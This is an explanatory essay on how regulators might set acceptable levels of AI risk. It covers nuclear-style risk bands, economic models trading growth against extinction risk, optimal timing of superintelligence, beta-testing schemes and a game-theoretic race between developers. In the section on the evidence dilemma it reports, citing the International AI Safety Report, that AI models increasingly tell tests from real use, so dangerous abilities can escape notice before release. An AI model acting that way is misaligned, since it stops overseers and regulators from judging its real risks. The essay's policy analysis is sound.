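# Acceptable Risk in AI Regulation: Using Models of Developer Behaviour to Avoid Rules That Are Too Weak or Too Strict

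## What acceptable risk means and why developers' behaviour matters

Acceptable risk is the level of risk that a decision-maker is willing to allow in return for the benefits of an activity. Regulators have long set such levels for aircraft, chemical plants and power stations, and governments now face the same task for artificial intelligence (AI). They have to set the level low enough to prevent avoidable harm but high enough to allow work that would do more good than harm. This is harder because developers react to the rules. A limit that looks cautious may leave their behaviour unchanged or push them into more dangerous behaviour. Economists and game theorists have therefore built models of how AI developers behave under different rules.

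### Likelihood, severity and the choice of baseline

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies that definition to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It gives the hypothetical example of a company whose new system adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. If the company releases the system, it accepts that increase, whether or not it has recorded the figure.

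Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected harm. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and the certain death of one person both come to one expected death, but few people would treat them as the same. Regulators mostly don't either, and tend to limit the risk of deaths by stating several pairs of likelihood and severity instead of one average.

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, that triggers specified safety measures. Testers can measure what a system can do far more easily than they can estimate how often people will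 use it to cause harm.

But ability is only a proxy for risk, and it can mislead in both directions. A system that could help design a toxin poses little danger if no malicious actor can access it, so a capability threshold that ignores likelihood may be too strict. Conversely, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that performance tests miss some risks entirely, such as those to fundamental rights. Koessler and colleagues would have companies start from a risk threshold, trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level then becomes the capability threshold for everyday decisions. They favour fixing the limit beforehand because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. But fixing the limit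 also strengthens the company's incentive to underestimate the risk.

The risk compared with the limit could be the risk before safety measures, which engineers call inherent risk, or the risk that remains after them, which they call residual risk. The European Union's AI Act requires that the residual risk of high-risk systems be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify a number.

Many AI developers look at marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the new system and the risk in some chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that the baseline varies from firm to firm and may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. If a firm lets each model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of some disaster, measured against the model before it, ten models in a row could pass and together add a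 full percentage point. A firm that measures itself against an equally dangerous rival would find no marginal risk. European transport regulators similarly ask that a new system be at least as safe as existing ones, but this method suits fields where the existing standard is stable.

### How Britain limits nuclear risk

Britain's nuclear industry shows what a numerical limit looks like after decades of use. HSE (1988), the Health and Safety Executive, wrote guidelines on tolerable risk after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B, had asked for them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses nuclear sites, still works within that framework. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, contains these boundaries:

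| Risk, as a chance per year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Radiation accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The figures for the public and for workers are one person's chance of dying in a year. Koessler and colleagues quote the public figures "per plant-year", as do Ziosi and colleagues, but ONR does not define them that way. For comparison, the yearly risk of dying in a road accident was also 1 in 10,000, according to *Nuclear safety*, an old factsheet from the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

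Most nuclear activities fall between the two boundaries, in a band that ONR calls tolerable. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that people who tolerate a risk, unlike those who accept it as it stands, live with it for a benefit and expect somebody to keep it under review and reduce it when possible. Operators in this band must show that they have made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

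The ALARP test is designed to favour safety. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten. At that factor, an operator would have to spend up to £10 million on a measure whose safety benefit was worth £1 million.

Most of the numerical boundaries have limited legal force. The duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies at every level of risk, including below one in a million, and inspectors use the bands mainly to decide where to spend their time. ONR may let a facility run above the upper boundary if its operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk quickly, because a store of hazardous material can't simply be switched off.

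How strict the system is in practice therefore depends on the people who apply it. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, told the Prime Minister that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and that regulation was central to the decline. He attributed the caution to incentives, because the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success" and firms close to a monopoly gain little by contesting a costly decision. He wanted the government, not the regulators, to define tolerable risk.

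His review is good evidence that people in the sector think it is over-regulated, but weaker evidence of how over-regulated it is. He takes the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and does not directly reference the consultation responses behind his case studies. He also credits the sector with an excellent safety record, which a critic could attribute to the caution he objects to. Ministers have sided with him. They expect to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. ONR's draft is part of its own response, and Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated Safety Assessment Principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

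The nuclear numbers would be hard to apply to AI. ONR does not use numerical risk estimates for security threats, because these threats come from an "intelligent adversary" who plans ahead. Cybercriminals and terrorists with access to a capable AI system are adversaries of this kind. The numbers would be hard to apply even to accidents, because reactor engineers can work through known faults one at a time, while Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable.

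### Two ways to get a limit wrong

Rules are too weak (under-regulation) when they let developers take risks whose expected harm to society exceeds the benefit, and too strict (over-regulation) when they prevent development whose expected benefit to society exceeds the harm. If a project would bring a benefit *B* but has a probability *p* of causing a disaster with harm *H*, it is worth allowing by this standard when *B* is greater than *p* × *H*.

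If a project would bring a benefit of £1 billion but could cause a disaster costing £100 billion, the break-even probability of disaster is 1%. A limit of 3% would allow a version with a 2% chance of disaster, so society would bear an expected loss of £2 billion for a gain of £1 billion. A limit of 0.1% would block a version with a 0.5% chance, so society would give up £1 billion to avoid an expected loss of £500 million.

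Under-regulation and over-regulation harm different people. If weak rules lead to a disaster, many of the victims will never have used the product or had any say in it. Courts and journalists can often identify these victims afterwards. Over-regulation harms people such as patients whose disease a system would have helped to cure, and who will probably never know that regulation affected them. It also harms small firms that cannot afford to comply. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, notes the worry that heavy regulation leaves a market to a few big companies.

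A regulator who fears blame will lean towards strict rules, since the people harmed by them rarely complain, while a firm that fears its competitors will lean towards weak ones. A government can relax a rule next year, but nobody can undo a large enough disaster, which is a reason for caution where the possible harm is extreme. This doesn't settle how much caution is right, because delaying a medicine also causes deaths that no later reform can reverse.

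### Why the text of a rule does not reveal its effect

A law might require safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The AI Act sets one such threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Some developers will run the tests, but others may train a model just below the threshold to avoid them. Ziosi and colleagues list this kind of gaming as a weakness of any scheme that sorts AI systems into classes.

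Developers can also respond to a law in ways other than evasion. A developer could pay for the tests and pass the cost on to customers, or use its contracts to make smaller firms that build products on its model do the checking. It could release models faster, either to get one out before the law takes effect or because the tests have made each release feel safer. It could also move to a country with no such law. The first country would then lose the benefits and might keep much of the risk, because software crosses borders easily. One law can produce all of these responses at once, and whether risk goes up or down depends on the mix.

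Waiting to see a technology's effects before regulating it also has drawbacks. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are plain, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

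Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in the *International AI Safety Report*. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. They report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. They also report that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, which makes later changes harder.

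Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold partly avoids the problem of locking in the wrong safety measures, because a regulator who limits the outcome need not choose the measures in advance. But the regulator then depends on risk estimates, which are the least reliable part of the exercise.

### Two tools for modelling developers

Researchers can use a model to try out a rule before anyone enacts it. In a simple example, two rival developers face the same choice between taking care and hurrying. The table gives one developer's payoff in each case, with numbers invented for illustration.

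| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 6 | 2 |
| Developer hurries | 8 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, a developer gets 2 more by hurrying. Both therefore hurry and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both took care. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. A developer who switched to taking care while the rival still hurried would drop from 4 to 2.

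A regulator could fine any developer that hurries. A fine of 1 would transfer money without changing behaviour, because hurrying would still earn a developer 1 more than taking care. A fine of 3 would make care the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers would switch. The same statute could therefore work or be useless depending only on the size of the fine.

The payoffs cover only the developers, so the equilibrium predicts what they will do but doesn't show whether the public should want it. If hurrying brought society large benefits at little risk, the fine of 3 would be over-regulation because it would stop developers from hurrying.

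A Nash equilibrium is easiest to justify when the players can reason their way to a best reply. Evolutionary game theory requires less reasoning from them. Han traces it to 1973, when the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used it to analyse contests between animals. In the biological version, animals with successful strategies leave more offspring. In the version applied to firms, developers copy whoever is doing well, and a strategy's success can depend on how many others already use it.

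If *x* is the share of developers who take care and *F* is the fine, careful developers in the example earn 2 + 4*x* on average, and hurrying ones earn 4 + 4*x* − *F*. A standard formula, the replicator equation, then gives the rate at which the careful share changes:

*dx/dt* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*F* − 2)

If the fine is below 2, the right-hand side is negative and careful developers gradually disappear, while above 2 they take over. The two tools agree here, but in games with several equilibria the evolutionary approach can also show which one a population is likely to reach from its starting point. The replicator equation assumes a very large population, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Chance matters more in small groups, so researchers use probability theory and computer simulation instead.

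A model like this can show which conditions matter and the direction of their effects. In the example, a fine works only if it exceeds the gain from cutting corners, so a market in which coming first is worth more needs a larger fine. That conclusion would hold with different numbers, but the figure of 2 depends on the payoffs invented for the example.

These models also assume the probability of a catastrophe. Han charts a race between AI developers with development speed on one axis and the risk of disaster on the other, and divides the chart into zones according to whether regulation is needed. The researcher picks a level of risk and calculates the behaviour that follows. A regulator therefore can't learn from more runs of the model whether the real risk is 1% or 30%, and so which zone the industry is in.

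## Economic models of how much risk the benefits of AI could justify

Even if every developer obeyed the rules, a regulator would still have to decide how much risk to allow. Requiring a project's benefit *B* to exceed *p* × *H* works well enough for harms that have a price, but badly when the harm is the death of everyone, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefit and because ten times the income isn't ten times as good. Economists address this by using utility, a measure of how much good a given level of consumption does a person.

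### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asks how long society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but could also kill everyone. Jones is an economist at Stanford University, and a journal published his paper the next year as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his model, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* for as long as the AI runs, and each year of running it carries a probability δ of human extinction. After *T* years consumption has risen from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*<sup>−δ*T*</sup>. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Death has a utility of zero. Society chooses *T* to make this expected utility as large as possible:

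*e*<sup>−δ*T*</sup> × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>)

The size of the population and the rate at which society discounts the future would multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice. One more year of AI raises consumption by *g* but brings a probability δ of losing everything that life is worth. Society should stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal, which happens when

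*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

The term *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. He starts from a standard figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old, spreads it over the 40 remaining years to get $250,000 a year, and divides that by average consumption of about $40,000.

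As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. Jones sets *g* at 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, to be deliberately generous to AI. If δ is 1%, then *g*/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

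| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Best rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ drops to 5. Life today is already worth 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Under logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk therefore lowers the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to zero. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up", so the table is a guide to how much a limit would depend on γ and δ, but not to where the limit should be.

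### A one-off gamble

A simpler calculation, based on Jones's value of 6, illustrates why γ matters so much. In it, society gets one chance to adopt AI, which kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by *m*. The break-even risk is the value of *p* at which expected utility with AI equals the 6 units people have without it.

With logarithmic utility, life after a successful adoption is worth 6 + ln *m*. Setting (1 − *p*)(6 + ln *m*) equal to 6 gives

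*p* = ln *m* / (6 + ln *m*)

With γ = 2, life is worth 7 − 1/*m*, which is also 6 when consumption stays where it is. The same step gives

*p* = (1 − 1/*m*) / (7 − 1/*m*)

| Consumption multiplies by | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% |
| No limit | 100% | 14% |

The two columns nearly agree for a doubling of consumption. They differ for larger gains because logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can justify any risk short of certain death. With γ = 2, utility cannot exceed 7, and people already have 6. Even unlimited wealth could add only one unit, so risking the existing six is worthwhile only if the chance of losing them is below one in seven.

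At the break-even risk, society is no better off than it would be without AI, so a sensible limit would be lower. Jones's stopping rule gives the best amount of risk instead of the largest tolerable amount, so for a 55-fold rise under logarithmic utility his result is 33%, below the break-even figure of 40%.

The risk people would accept also depends on how much they consume. Jones points out that those with low consumption gain more from growth, and so would accept larger gambles than the rich. Extinction would kill both groups, so a single limit has to apply to people who would reasonably choose different ones. The formula also fits poor countries badly. With γ = 2 and the same ceiling of 7, it gives a negative value of life for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. That can't be right, which is a reason to apply the figures only to rich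 countries.

### Longer lives and later generations

AI might do more than raise consumption. In a second model, Jones has society take a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and then compares the result with an economy that grows at 2% a year without it. He also tries a version in which AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest one-off risks that adoption could justify:

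| What AI delivers | γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption at once and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For γ = 2, unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1% here, half of the one-in-seven risk in the one-off gamble. The risk is lower because ordinary growth of 2% a year, with Jones's discounting, would close half of the gap to the utility ceiling without any AI.

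When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives affect how much risk is justified far more than extra consumption does. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the way that extra consumption does, and they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Even a very rich person therefore has a reason to accept some risk for another century of life.

The effect of counting future generations depends on what would happen to them without AI. If AI is their only route to greater wealth, including them does not change the break-even risk in the one-off gamble, because the potential loss and gain grow in proportion. But suppose that ten generations of equal size count equally, and that AI doubles consumption for the first while the other nine would have reached that level anyway. With logarithmic utility, the break-even risk then falls from 10% to about 1%, because society would be risking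 all ten generations to enrich one.

Jones finds the same pattern when he discounts the future less. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, even if the reward is unlimited consumption. If AI does lengthen lives, a lower discount rate raises the highest acceptable risk, from 30% to 91% for γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, because every later generation would also live longer. He keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster. In a simpler case with a constant number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

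These high figures depend on assuming that the death rate would never fall without AI. If medicine would eventually achieve the same gains more safely, developing AI early would bring them forward by some decades but risk losing them altogether. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse and would accept less risk.

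### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives much further. He compares building superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability, to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He thinks this comparison is better than the one some critics make to Russian roulette. He adopts a person-affecting view, which in his paper means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

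He gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

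The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, but Bostrom is more interested in when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. In his calculations the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety work goes slowly. Delays are longest when safety progress is neither fast nor very slow, because fast progress soon lowers the risk and very slow progress means waiting achieves little. In many of the cases he considers, he favours moving quickly until the system is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

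How long a delay is justified depends heavily on whose interests count, as a rough calculation shows. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people, or around 0.75% of those now alive, would die during a year's delay. If everyone who lived until the launch would gain the same long life, a year's delay is worth it for existing people when it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If a hundred future generations of the same size also count, and would enjoy the benefits whenever the launch came, a cut of less than 0.01 points is enough. A regulator who counts future generations could therefore accept Bostrom's other assumptions and still defend a much longer delay.

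The most common objection is that people who don't yet exist matter too, and extinction would deprive them of their lives. The calculation also misses much of what existing people want. Parents want their children to outlive them, and most people want the world to go on after their own death. Someone might accept a dangerous operation for themselves but refuse to impose the same risk on everyone they know. Bostrom's simplest calculation also treats 1,400 years of life as worth 35 times as much as 40 years. If the value of a life rose only with the square root of its length, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 83%, which is still far above any limit that a safety regulator uses. His more elaborate models include this kind of diminishing value.

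In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects on his own behalf as well as that of future people, because at 58 he sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65. Someone who considers only people alive today can also reject accelerationism if they doubt that a launch would bring such long lives, or expect that a delay would make the launch much safer.

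Critics sometimes overstate what Bostrom claims in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The forum version opens with a warning that it leaves out factors that anyone choosing the best timeline would have to consider, and in the discussion of the paper he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. The view is still useful for describing incentives, because the people who run AI companies are alive now. The forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* puts the risk that humanity could rationally accept at a few percent, and finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. An executive who hoped to live for centuries could sincerely judge a launch worthwhile at a risk that is too high for everyone else, and a rule that allowed that risk would be too weak.

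Jones's results also change if society can wait. Tom Houlden extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* so that society can pause before deploying AI. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pause lengths. With the corrected code, the optimal pause is longer than zero in some cases.

### Waiting while the damage is still unknown

Besides safety research, another reason to wait is that people may learn more about how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, which they call a disaster, though it falls short of extinction. If one happens, some sectors that switched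 can't switch back, and the damage they suffer grows with the technology's power.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. If μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the rate at which a dangerous technology reveals itself, then

*dμ/dt* = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By this formula, the probability that one is coming drops to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using it. The sectors with the least to lose should therefore adopt it first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

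Surprisingly, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that the old technology improves by 2% a year, that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

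Those dates are sensitive to how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so permanent damage that grows at a rate *g* has a present value of 1/(0.04 − *g*) times the first year's damage. That multiple is 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%, which accounts for much of the extra caution. At the 10% growth that Jones assumes, the present value would be infinite and the model would give no answer. The general result that faster growth is a reason to adopt later is more useful to a regulator than the dates, but even that reverses if the damage would be small compared with the technology's output.

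Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society discovers the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people learn about harms mainly by using a system, slow adoption would also slow that learning. Early use might then be worth some risk, if it can be reversed.

Firms left to themselves would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a tax on each sector's use of the technology, equal to the expected damage that falls on others:

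τ = μλη × (δ − γ) / (ρ − *g*) × *Q*

In this formula η is the chance that a sector can't switch back, δ is the damage to society, γ is the part of that damage the firm bears, ρ is the discount rate and *Q* is the quality of the technology. (The letters δ and γ have different meanings in Jones's model.) If a sector's damage to society would be four times its output, and its firms would bear half of that damage, the example's figures give a starting tax of about 71% of output at 2.6% growth. At 3.8% growth the tax would be five times output, which amounts to a ban.

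Setting the same tax for every sector would often be a mistake, because it could delay adoption but not change which sectors adopt first. Firms that would lose little from the harm AI causes always adopt early. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms, which may profit from AI-made disinformation even if it is disastrous for democracy. They show that a government can always improve on having no rules by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to use it. To choose those sectors well, the regulator has to know where the damage would be worst.

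### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Developers may also believe that the risk is lower than the regulator thinks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) centres on that disagreement. In its model, a single developer has built a system and can release it to everyone, test it on a limited number of users, or hold it back. The harm to the public rises with the number of users, and the developer bears little or none of it. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

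The standard economic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. A government can collect it after the harm occurs, as a court does when it awards damages. In the model, collecting the tax afterwards works when the regulator and the developer agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay too little. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth £100 million, and the regulator sees a 10% chance of £2 billion in harm. The expected harm is £200 million, so by the regulator's estimate the release should not happen. A developer who puts the chance at 2% expects to pay only £40 million and goes ahead.

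Bankruptcy makes this worse because a company with only £500 million to lose expects to pay £50 million even if it accepts the regulator's 10% estimate, so the release still looks profitable. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore see limited liability as a further reason to act before release.

The government could instead tax developers in advance for the harm it expects. A high enough tax can stop a harmful full release by taking away all the revenue. The tax works less well for testing, because the number of people a developer wants to test a system on depends on how likely the developer thinks a good result is. A single tax rate therefore leads some developers to test on too many people and others on too few. The regulator could adjust the rate for each developer's beliefs, but it would have to ask developers what they believe. Pessimists would pay less, so every developer would have a reason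 to claim to be pessimistic.

Their solution has two stages:

1. The regulator approves systems whose expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. For the others it allows a beta test, a trial release with a cap on the number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator uses the results to approve a wide release or order a withdrawal.

In the model, every developer wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator would allow, so the regulator can set a cap without knowing what developers believe, and all of them will test up to it. The regulator sets the cap higher when a test is likely to reveal something useful, and lower when each extra user adds more expected harm.

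Some companies already do something quite close to this. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026 to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. This is evidence that a developer may choose to test this way, but not that it would choose the scale a regulator would want.

The claim that taxes fail applies to a tax at a constant rate per user. According to the paper, a tax that took all the revenue of any developer who departed from the approved numbers would work as well as the proposed scheme, though in practice it would be the same rule enforced through the tax office.

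A more serious limitation is that they measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which may be wrong. In the example above, if the developer's 2% estimate is correct, a regulator who blocks the release costs society £60 million. The scheme then over-regulates, unless the test results change the regulator's mind. Developers have commercial reasons to be optimistic, but regulators also have a reason to be pessimistic, because they fear blame.

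The scheme also requires that releases can be reversed. If a release can't be undone, the regulator can't use the test results to withdraw the system, so it has to approve or forbid the system based on the first estimate. A system that could cause a catastrophe during a small trial would raise a similar problem, because in the model the amount of harm depends on the number of users.

Other economists put more trust in liability. Joshua Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a choice between two competing technologies and finds that liability after harm occurs does better than restrictions imposed beforehand in many scenarios. The disagreement is mostly about the circumstances. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves say that liability works well when developers know much more about the risk than regulators do, when the two sides broadly agree about it, and when courts can trace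 the harm and make the developer pay. Testing and approval work better when beliefs differ widely or the damage could exceed what any company owns.

However, their developer has no competitors. A company with a rival close behind might release a system early even if it fully agreed with the regulator about the risk.

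## A race model that shows when safety rules help and when they cost

In *To Regulate or Not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues built a game in which rival developers race for a prize. They wanted to know when requiring developers to work safely would leave them better off and when it would do damage. They used a model because there was little data on how developers race. The abstract of the journal version, published in 2020, adds that developers who believe they are in a race may cut corners even if there isn't one.

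### How the race works

Two developers compete for a dominant position in a field of AI. Reaching it takes *W* rounds of work at normal speed, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*. Along the way, they sell what they have built. This market is worth *b* per round, and the developers divide it in proportion to their speed.

In each round, every developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs an extra *c* for tests and other precautions. Unsafe work avoids that cost and is *s* times as fast, where *s* is greater than 1. If *W* is 100 and *s* is 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds and wins the whole prize against a safe rival, who needs 100. Developers who finish together split the prize.

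A developer that works unsafely throughout the race has a probability *p* of a setback in which it loses everything it earned, including the prize. If it works unsafely half the time, the probability is half as large. Each round also carries a chance that someone discovers the unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round.

Each developer follows one of three strategies: always work safely, always work unsafely, or start safely and then copy what its rival did in the previous round. This conditional strategy lets a cautious developer respond to a reckless one.

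The developers belong to a population of 100, and from time to time one of them compares its average earnings with another's and may copy it. If the first earns *f*<sub>1</sub> and the second earns *f*<sub>2</sub>, the first copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−β(*f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>)</sup>)

β measures how strongly earnings affect whether one developer copies another. When β is zero, the chance of copying is 50%, and when it is very large, developers nearly always copy whoever earns more. Very occasionally, a developer picks a strategy at random.

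In one of their examples of a short race, Han and colleagues set *B* to 10,000, *W* to 100, *b* to 4, *c* to 1, *s* to 1.5 and β to 0.1, with a 50% chance of discovery in each round. Suppose *p* is 60%. By their formulas, a lone unsafe developer among 99 safe ones earns about 60 per round, while the safe ones earn about 50. A safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one will copy it 73% of the time. A lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones earns about 2 per round, while the unsafe ones earn about 31, and an unsafe developer that compares itself with the safe one will copy it only 5% of the time. Unsafe work therefore spreads until almost everyone does it, and developers earn about 31 each per round instead of the 51 they would have earned if all had stayed safe.

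### The three zones of a short race

A race counts as short when the prize, divided by the number of rounds it takes to win, is far larger than the market income from each round. In the example, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4. Market income and the cost of safety are then small enough to ignore, which simplifies the game. The table below gives payoffs in units of *B*/2*W*, the amount each of two safe developers earns per round.

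| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 1 | 0 |
| Developer works unsafely | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

An unsafe developer that beats a safe one gets the whole prize instead of half, which accounts for the 2. It also needs fewer rounds to win, so its earnings per round are *s* times higher. It keeps these earnings only if it avoids a setback, and the probability of avoiding one is 1 − *p*. Two unsafe developers split the prize.

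Developers do better as a group when all of them work safely if 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

That doesn't mean they will work safely. To find out which strategy copying favours, suppose that a developer is equally likely to face a safe rival or an unsafe one. Working safely then earns (1 + 0)/2 on average, and working unsafely earns (2*s* + *s*)(1 − *p*)/2. Safe work earns more if 1 is greater than 3*s*(1 − *p*), or

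*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Game theorists call a strategy that passes this test risk-dominant. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to spread from a single developer to everyone else than the other strategy is. The conditional strategy has the same boundary as unconditional safety, because a developer who begins safely against an unsafe rival has already lost the race.

When *s* is 1.5, the boundaries are 33% and 78%, and they divide races into three zones.

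| Zone | Risk of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What copying selects | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone | Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Lowers earnings |
| Dilemma zone | 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work | Raises earnings |
| Compliance zone | Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | Little or none |

At a risk of 60%, an unsafe developer earns 1.2 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. As in the earlier example of two rivals, both therefore hurry, and each earns 0.6 instead of the 1 they would earn if both were safe. A safety rule raises their earnings only in this middle zone, and Han and colleagues warn that the same rule in the innovation zone would destroy the gains from faster work.

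Both boundaries rise as unsafe work becomes faster.

| Speed of unsafe work (*s*) | Safety is better for the group above | Copying selects safety above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
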